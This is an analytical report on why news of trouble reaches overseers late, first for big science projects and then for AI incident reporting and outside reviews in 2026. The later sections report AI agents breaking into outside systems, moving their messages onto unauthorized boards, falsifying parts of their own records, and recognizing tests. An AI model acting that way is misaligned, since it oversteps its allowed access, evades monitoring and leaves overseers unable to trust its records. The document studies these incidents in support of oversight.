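The model has one funder and one group of staff, so it cannot show which manager in a chain will fail to pass on bad news. At Livermore, an engineer reported the overrun without any special reward, but the laser director did not pass the report on. The model also assumes that the funder understands the reports it receives, but NASA headquarters did not in 2009.

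### When staff expect success to excuse the overrun

Staff may also keep quiet about trouble because they expect few consequences for reporting it late. In a 2012 report on why NASA projects miss their budgets, the agency's Inspector General described "Hubble psychology," an expectation among staff that a project in trouble will get more money and that scientific success will later overshadow the overrun.

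The name refers to the Hubble Space Telescope, which most people now remember for its pictures, though it ran far over budget and reached orbit in 1990 with a flawed mirror. Ballhaus and colleagues put its cost, in 2010 dollars, at $4.7 billion up to launch and $5.8 billion by the time astronauts had corrected for the flaw in 1993.

In Levitt and Snyder's terms, the belief that the funder will rescue a failing project weakens the penalty for staying silent. Staff who hold it have little to gain from a warning and may lose the project by giving one. The belief was reasonable at NASA, which had rescued earlier missions, and Congress later rescued Webb. It was less reasonable at the Super Collider, which had produced no science when the House voted on it. Staff may therefore be most tempted to delay bad news until they have built enough to make cancellation look wasteful.

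### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People also avoid giving bad news when they have almost nothing at stake. Psychologists call this the mum effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested it in a 1970 experiment. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the procedure. Each of 36 participants was busy with a task when an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was absent, should call home. Some heard that the news from home was good and others that it was bad. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the absent person arrived.

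All but one participant mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% said so. When it was bad, only 26% did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything more about the call.

In a 1972 follow-up, the person who walked in was either the intended recipient of the message or a bystander. When it was a bystander, 85% of participants described the news. When it was the recipient, everyone passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. This is a problem for a reporting chain because bad news will usually hurt the manager one level up.

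These were brief encounters between strangers, and nobody had a duty to report. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who were told to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The students chose to deliver bad news in person significantly more often than by telephone or memo. The news was going down the hierarchy, so the result may not apply to reports to a boss or a funder. If it does, bad news will often leave no document, and lags measured from written records will be too short. Few of the Super Collider's progress meetings left useful minutes.

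The mum effect only partly explains why the bad news came late at NIF. On March 30, 1999, an engineer gave the Department of Energy's project director few details, but told the laser director the same day that the project needed $300 million more. Someone who is blunt with a boss but vague with an outsider is probably acting out of loyalty or on instructions rather than out of shyness about bad news.

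Readers also contribute to the problem when they don't ask what is missing from a report. In theory, they should be suspicious of someone who could easily disclose good news but says nothing, so even people with mediocre news should prefer to disclose it. In laboratory experiments, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* found that senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the less favorable, and that receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Funders rarely get such feedback, since the true cost of a large project may not be clear for a decade. The Department of Energy could have asked why NIF's reports lacked the updated cost estimates that its own rules required.

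### Biased status reports in software projects

The closest research on routine progress reports is on software projects. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace estimated in 2007 that 60% of status reports on high-risk software projects are biased, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. By those figures, about 40% of all reports are too optimistic and 20% are too pessimistic.

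These estimates are rough. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) report in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* that the estimates came from a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. Nobody had compared a large set of reports with the true state of the projects. The estimates also cover only the slant that managers add to what they believe, not any honest mistakes in those beliefs.

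Surveys give some idea of where reporting is most biased. Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies, and found that they were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. The Super Collider and NIF had all three traits. Other surveys that Keil and colleagues review found more misreporting among ambitious people and in organizations where self-interest prevails, and less where people follow rules strictly.

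Levitt and Snyder favor auditors as a remedy because an auditor who did not cause the problem has no motive to hide it. That advantage can fade, since an auditor who misses a fraud then has a mistake to hide, and a consultant who helps run a project becomes responsible for its results.

Keil and colleagues found another difficulty when they studied nine software projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's money. They conducted 118 interviews with 95 people. In some projects, staff considered the auditors unfair and unhelpful, and became guarded in their reports. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and demanded more, which made the staff even more guarded.

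The board itself sponsored the study, and the researchers chose the nine projects for variety, so the interviews cannot show how often this happens. But something similar may have happened at the Super Collider, where the contractor had its own people sit in on GAO's interviews. The auditors depended on the project's staff for information, though their own incentives may have been good.

Better reports would not help if their readers ignored them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, senior executives often ignore the bad news that employees give them. In December 1998, Department of Energy managers ignored concerns about NIF from one of the department's own offices.

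### Optimism or deliberate understatement?

Some projects are in trouble from the start because their first budget is too low. The best-known data on this come from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates available when governments decided to build. Final costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects and averaged 28% above it across the whole sample.

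| Type of project | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| Rail | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% |
| Roads | 20% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained this pattern. They argued that if forecasters were making honest mistakes, their estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and would improve with experience. Instead, cost estimates were too low for most projects and in every period they studied. They added that the data were not final proof, which would require asking many forecasters about their intentions.

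The argument has a gap, because honest estimates can also produce one-sided errors. People who are consistently optimistic will underestimate costs without lying. Choosing among proposals can have the same effect. Suppose three honest teams propose projects that will each really cost $1 billion, and estimate them at $800 million, $1 billion and $1.2 billion. The legislature funds the project with the lowest estimate, and it overruns by 25%. Anyone who studies only completed projects will not see the $1.2 billion estimate, which was too high.

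*Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) summarizes a broader attack made that year by Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two academics in Australia. They argued that the sample was unrepresentative and that error and lying were not the only possible explanations, since projects also change after approval. They cited a study of 836 Australian transport projects in which only 34% went over budget.

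Bent Flyvbjerg replied that the 2002 article had already said its sample was probably not representative, and that a later set of 2,062 projects gave similar results. He agreed that projects change, but said planners keep underestimating how much. That is a fair answer on scope changes, but the gap between 34% and 86% is harder to interpret because the two studies covered different projects and may have started from different estimates.

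In the reply, Flyvbjerg mainly blamed planners' psychology, a milder charge than lying. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), which sets out Flyvbjerg's later position, proposes that deliberate distortion is the main bias on big, politically important projects, and that honest misjudgment is likely as well.

Cost figures alone cannot establish what people intended. Testimony is more useful, and it is available for two of the science projects. Officials admitted knowing that NIF's first budget was too low, and Luciano Maiani admitted that CERN's managers had cut their groups' estimates.

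But NIF's managers were overconfident too. Senior officials told GAO that the laboratory's "can-do" culture had led the managers to convince first themselves and then others that they needed no outside help. The low budget also made later trouble harder to foresee, because the managers saved money by dismantling Beamlet, a prototype laser that engineers could have used to study problems the project later ran into. A deliberately understated budget can therefore leave the people who later run the project genuinely surprised by its problems.

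### How structure hides information

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation that doesn't depend on lying or unusual optimism. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the rules, and that the organization had made the danger hard to see, an effect she called structural secrecy. Her findings contradicted the usual account, which was that managers under pressure had knowingly ignored their engineers' warnings.

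Bad news can be delayed in several ways. Specialists understand their own part of a system but little of their neighbors' work. Each level of management condenses what it receives, so senior officials see conclusions without the doubts behind them. Short reports can omit an important detail, and readers can miss it in long ones. Outside regulators depend on the organization they oversee for information and technical expertise.

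Vaughan also described how an organization can come to accept a warning sign. When engineers first found damage to the seals, they analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle flew safely, which gave them a precedent for accepting damage the next time, and over several years they came to treat a problem they had not expected as routine. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

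Webb fits both ideas well. A long list of threats at Goddard became a single color on a chart at headquarters. At the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, the telescope's project manager was four levels below the chief executive, according to Ballhaus and colleagues. Managers had also become used to postponing work before the practice began to do serious damage.

Structural secrecy fits almost any large organization, which weakens it as an explanation. Every big project has specialists, summaries and levels of management, yet some report trouble much sooner than others. A better test is whether reporting changes when the structure does. NASA tightened its oversight of Webb after the 2010 review, and Congress learned of the sunshield delay much faster than it had learned of the 2008 shortfall. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one project, and the delay was easier to recognize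 than the shortfall.

### Matching the explanations to the cases

No single explanation covers all the late news. The table gives the one that seems to fit each case best.

| Case | Best explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Super Collider, total cost | Officials preferred the estimate that Congress was more likely to fund | Why Congress kept paying once it knew |
| Super Collider, foreign money | Officials had reason to fear what Congress would do | Any sincere hope that Japan would contribute |
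| Super Collider, construction | Structural secrecy: nobody was responsible for studying the cost reports | The control reports that the subcontractor changed |
| NIF, 1995 budget | Deliberate understatement | The managers' overconfidence |
| NIF, 1998 to 1999 | The cost of reporting to those responsible, as in the early-warning model | The delay inside the department |
| Webb, 2008 to 2010 | Structural secrecy, with optimism about the reserves | Why the review board set aside the independent estimate |
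| Large Hadron Collider, 1996 budget | Deliberate understatement under a tight budget | The council's failure to ask for new estimates |
| ITER, start date | The difficulty of getting seven members to agree on a new date and find more money | The pressure on staff not to challenge the schedule |

The evidence about why the news came late is strongest for NIF, where auditors had both dated events and admissions from the people involved. Structural secrecy cannot explain NIF's delay in the spring of 1999, because two dozen senior officials had already agreed on the problem. The explanation for Webb depends more on what officials later said about their own thinking.

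ITER fits the research least well. Most of the theories are about why people fail to pass on bad news, but ITER's council had received an outside assessment that the schedule was unrealistic. The closest parallel is the executive who ignores a warning, except that the council was also the funder.

The cases of prompt reporting fit the early-warning model, though they do not prove it. CERN's managers had little reason to fear that the council would cancel the collider, and they reported the new estimate within weeks. On Mars Sample Return, where cancellation was a real danger, the worst of the news came from an outside board whose members had not designed the mission or set its budget.

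### Selection and hindsight

All these explanations come from an unrepresentative group of projects. Legislators order inquiries into projects that surprise them, so a project that reports its problems promptly and fixes them seldom gets a detailed history. Suppose 100 projects run into trouble and half of them report it promptly. If inquiries follow 5 of the 50 prompt reports and 40 of the 50 late ones, 40 of the 45 inquiries, or 89%, will describe late reporting, although only half the projects reported late.

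Some problems that are reported late also go uninvestigated because they do little damage. The overrun on CERN's previous collider, for example, was small enough for the laboratory to absorb.

Selection also makes it hard to identify causes. Investigators found thin oversight, optimistic managers and divided responsibilities at the troubled projects, but these may be just as common at projects that went well. To find out, someone would have to compare reporting on both kinds of project. GAO's yearly assessments of NASA's major projects could be a starting point, since they cover the whole group, not only the projects in trouble.

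Hindsight adds another distortion. In experiments published by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more likely than those who didn't, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. A review panel is in the same position because it knows which warning came true, and it can easily forget how many other warnings its predecessors were receiving.

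Vaughan argued that the shuttle's damaged seals looked like a clear series of warnings only after the accident. At the time, the signals were mixed, because flights with damage alternated with flights without it. Some signals were weak, and others had become routine.

Webb's red ratings raise the same question. Suppose 20 of every 100 projects end in a serious overrun, and all 20 of them, along with 40 of the other 80, had repeated red ratings on cost. Then only 20 of the 60 projects with red ratings, or one in three, were in serious trouble. An official who saw only the ratings would have had good reason to investigate but not to assume a serious overrun. Nobody has published the real proportions for NASA, so it is hard to say how badly officials misjudged the first few ratings.

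The same caution applies to independent cost estimates. The high estimates for the Super Collider and Webb are well known because later events made them look sound. An independent estimate that proved much too high would embarrass nobody and probably wouldn't lead to an audit. Without knowing how many such estimates there were, we cannot tell from these two cases how often an agency would be right to reject a high estimate.

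Hindsight influences documents less when they were written before the outcome was known. The date when NIF's senior officials agreed about the overrun does not depend on anyone's memory, nor does the half-billion-dollar gap between NASA's approved budget for Webb and its own estimators' figure. Judgments about what a manager "should have" recognized are weaker evidence, particularly when they rest on interviews held after the project's troubles became public.

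## How trouble at frontier AI developers is reported in 2026

Accounts of what went wrong at AI developers in 2026 are too recent for hindsight to have distorted them much, but the developers hold most of the evidence. They usually find dangerous behavior in their own tests, on their own computers, and until recently they alone decided how much to tell anyone else. California and the European Union now require some reports. New laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

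### What developers publish

When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, which describes its tests of the model and their results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes periodic risk reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists ways the company's argument could be wrong. For example, the models may conceal abilities, or may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment.

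The report also records changes to two of the thresholds Anthropic measures risk against, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps people make new biological or chemical weapons. Anyone comparing two risk reports therefore has to check whether the thresholds changed between them, just as whether a NASA project is on schedule depends on when its baseline was set.

A system card can describe only the problems that testing finds. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had broken into outside organizations' computers during security tests. Its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behavior, but Anthropic conceded that its pre-release testing had not revealed a problem this severe.

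### What the law requires

The table shows the main duties as of December 2026. The White House accord is voluntary.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
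| Same law | Large frontier developers | Send the same office summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Have an independent audit | Yearly, from 2028 |
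| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of a code of practice |
| White House accord | Six companies | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | December 31, 2026 |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

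The 15-day rule covers only four kinds of incident. Three of them require that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophic risk came true. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state may therefore never receive a report of a near miss that hurts nobody.

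The public will learn little directly from these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information from them, starting in 2027. The law that requires the reports also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally.

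New York has a shorter limit of 72 hours and has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When the governor signed the law in December 2025, the governor's office said the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that takes a month to determine this could then report the incident a month after it happened and still be on time. NASA's deadline for reporting overruns has the same weakness. A first violation of the New York law can cost a developer up to $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size.

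Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until 2028, no American state will require an outsider to check whether a developer's published safety claims are true.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets its signatories different deadlines for reporting different harms. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer can therefore send an incomplete first report before it knows the cause. Signatories also send the AI Office a safety report on each model before release. They must use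 outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators," according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors check a company against a stated standard, so for the first month they may have little to check against except the company's own promises.

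### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
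|---|---|
| May | Agents start using unauthorized message boards during training, by OpenAI's later account |
| June 26 | A model first gains administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, according to OpenAI |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 13 to 19 | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |
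| July 29 | OpenAI and METR agree on the scope of an outside investigation |
| August 1 | METR submits a first report to OpenAI |
| August 26 | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* dates OpenAI's disclosure to July 21, eight days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. That is a short delay compared with those in the science projects, but the full reporting lag may be longer. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. If someone at OpenAI wrote that down at the time, the lag was about two months.

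METR's outside review does not establish who at OpenAI noticed the trouble first, or when, because METR was not asked to find out. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, nearly all about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to fix the problem.

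OpenAI also chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which it said ran from the first administrator access to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are sensible for a study of the break-in, but they leave out the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. An official would need to know about both to judge how old the problem was and whether it was over.

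Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for the records they wanted. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

The records were far from complete at first. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, which logged individual agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. METR warned in its first report that it could not draw confident conclusions from the transcripts. On August 3, METR proposed a broader set, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing one because assembling more would take a long time.

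To check how much it was missing, METR then took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to find the transcript each came from. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that METR had seen only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back on August 15 and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, which raised the share to just over 90%.

The fuller set changed the findings, because METR learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records. A report published in early August would have omitted this. The investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, and the last two were probably worth the wait, since OpenAI had already disclosed the incident.

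METR's reliance on OpenAI's models was another difficulty for its independence. Because there was so much to read, METR gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. It found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had misled it. METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

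OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's text except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. In 1999, the project manager for the National Ignition Facility edited an outside review, and Congress received no such notice.

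OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. METR admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its judgment calls, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator who needs a company's permission to return will always have this worry. The Decoder reports that METR favors much deeper investigations, which would trace a model's behavior to its training and check whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that these could take weeks or months.

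It is unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report the break-in. No injuries are known, so the answer depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The agents tampered with their records during a test of hacking, not of deception, which suggests that the law did require a report. OpenAI could argue that the incident did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Because the state keeps these reports confidential, outsiders cannot easily find out whether the company filed one.

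### The British test

Later in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organization.

This time AISI had helped to cause the problem it discovered. Its *Incident Report* says that the model's actions began on July 25 and that the institute's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of July 28. They stopped every run within about an hour. AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the people the model had contacted. AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the discovery.

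AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately left internet access on and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. It also acknowledged that nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran, and that in some runs faulty instructions had led the model to infer that it could not succeed within the rules. These admissions make the rest of the account more believable, because an agency that investigates itself has reasons to leave such things out.

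The first report doesn't give the date AISI told Anthropic or OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 unauthorized actions. As iTnews noted, AISI named only two of the seven models it tested. AISI also could not yet tell how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. Anthropic promised its own investigation in a statement that day, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

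Anthropic and AISI both published longer studies on October 23, 87 days after the discovery. Each chose its own questions and wrote its own text, though it is not clear whether either saw or commented on the other's draft. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. AISI's August total of ten also included the run with OpenAI's model, so the two counts agree. AISI (2026) described its first report as only a first step, and it spent part of the time between its two reports making its test systems more secure.

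The two studies agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain it, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. The second explanation is much less reassuring, and a single report that both bodies had to approve might have given it less space.

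AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It recommended that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks it is in a simulation. This also bears on what developers should report, because a developer that excluded such cases would be relying on the model's own justification for its behavior.

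Both studies came from organizations with a stake in the findings, since AISI had run the test and Anthropic had made the model. In August AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, but AISI and METR were still working out the scope.

### What Anthropic missed in its own records

Anthropic had disclosed a separate group of incidents on July 30, five days before AISI's report. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

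The first written record of the January incident was therefore the model's transcript, which no one read for about seven months. If a legal deadline ran from discovery, the clock would not have started until August. Anthropic found the incident because it was preparing for an outside review, before METR had examined anything.

In the July 30 disclosure, Anthropic also mistakenly wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation after concluding that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It attributed the mistake to its desire to disclose quickly. Anthropic was still right to publish in July, because the organizations whose systems Claude had entered needed to know promptly, but it could have described what had happened and left the explanation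 for later.

METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate these incidents is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

### How much outside reviewers may see and print

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and the terms of these reviews changed considerably during 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

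*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. An unused veto still matters, because readers cannot tell how many critical reviews a company has blocked unless they know how many reviews METR has written as well as how many have been published.

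On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic gave up its veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

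| METR's review | What METR saw | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, August 26 | Records of just over 90% of the relevant activity; nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 20 | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 5 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

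The November work shows both the value and the limits of closer access. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that improves itself could become dangerous faster than people can make it safe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

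The closer access did produce a disagreement that the public could not have discovered alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of the difference was in how Anthropic summarized its own view. Its public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"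 would have been more informative. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the figure was to 2 and how unsure the company was.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence from 2026 that bad news can reach a developer's leaders and change what they do. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had called off the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

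OpenAI's testers found a problem, and their warning reached people who could stop the release and who acted on it before the public had the model. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI probably found this warning easier to accept than many others. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so shelving the earlier model delayed its flagship by only weeks. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. Managers might respond differently to a warning about a model with no replacement on the way.

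Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a warning that managers heeded than one they rejected. If managers overrule their testers and release a model, they have no reason to announce the disagreement. One shelved release therefore cannot show how often OpenAI's leaders listen to their testers.

Much about this case is not public, including the full test results, the date of the first bad one and whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell how long the news took to reach the company's leaders. No outside reviewer's account is available, whereas METR's supplied some of the missing details about the break-in. California's law does not make these details public either, because it requires a public report only when a developer deploys a new model. If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra internally, it would send a summary of any catastrophic risks it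 had assessed to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps such summaries confidential.

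## Which lessons carry over to reporting on AI risk

The warning from OpenAI's testers about GPT-6.1 Astra reached people who could stop its release, but the engineer's warning about NIF reached no one above the laser director for six months. A remedy that would have helped at Livermore may therefore be unnecessary or ineffective at an AI developer.

AI developers also have no legislature or council that pays for their work and can stop it. The nearest equivalent is an overseer, a public body that can demand information from a developer or restrict what it does.

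### What the projects and the developers have in common

In both big science projects and frontier AI, the people doing the work know far more than the people they answer to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and public products. When developers allow more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

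Reviewers also depend on what the organization gives them. The firm that praised NIF's management never heard about the overrun, and METR at first saw only about 30% of the relevant activity in the Hugging Face break-in.

Candor can also hurt an organization in both settings. A project that admits to an overrun may lose its funding, and a developer that reports a dangerous ability may have to delay a model while its rivals release theirs. The threat to a developer is often smaller, because it has other models to sell, while Livermore had only one giant laser. But a warning about a developer's training methods could affect every model it makes, and its managers might resist such a warning as strongly as Livermore's managers did.

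### Where the comparison breaks down

Catastrophic risk lacks the unit and baseline that let an auditor show that a project's cost is $47 million over budget. The closest thing to a baseline is the set of risk thresholds in a developer's safety framework, which the developer writes and can change.

The final bill also eventually settles an argument about a project's cost, but a good safety record settles little about the risk of rare disasters. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for each model it releases, and a critic puts it at 1 in 100, ten safe releases would barely help show who is right.

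- If the developer is right, the chance of ten safe releases was 0.999^10, or about 99%.
- If the critic is right, it was 0.99^10, or about 90%.

Both expected this result, so it hardly helps an overseer choose between them. Near misses are much more informative, so leaving many of them out is a serious weakness in California's reporting rule.

Early, uncertain warnings are worth more in AI than in big science projects, because Congress could pay for Webb's overrun but nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills people. By Levitt and Snyder's break-even formula, an AI model that would bring $1 billion in benefits but could do $99 billion in damage needs a 99% chance of success (99 ÷ (99 + 1)), so a 2% chance of disaster is reason enough to hold it back. But 98 of every 100 such warnings will look mistaken afterward, so the people who gave them will need protection.

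Delay also matters more, because models change quickly. Claude Mythos 5, which misbehaved in AISI's test in July 2026, was two versions old by mid-November. If news of the misbehavior had taken as long to reach the overseer as news of NIF's trouble did, the overseer would have been reading about a model the developer had already replaced.

Even a prompt review of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and wants to place its own staff inside developers, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. But METR found that agents were using unauthorized message boards by May, which supports Apollo's argument.

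Developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot freeze part of their budget as CERN's council did in 2001. Brundage and colleagues suggest other kinds of pressure, such as requiring audits of companies that sell AI to the government and settling what insurers will cover. These would probably influence a developer less than the threat of losing its whole budget.

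Another difference from the science projects is that an AI model may recognize a test and behave better because of it. NIF's laser could not mislead a reviewer, though its managers could. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

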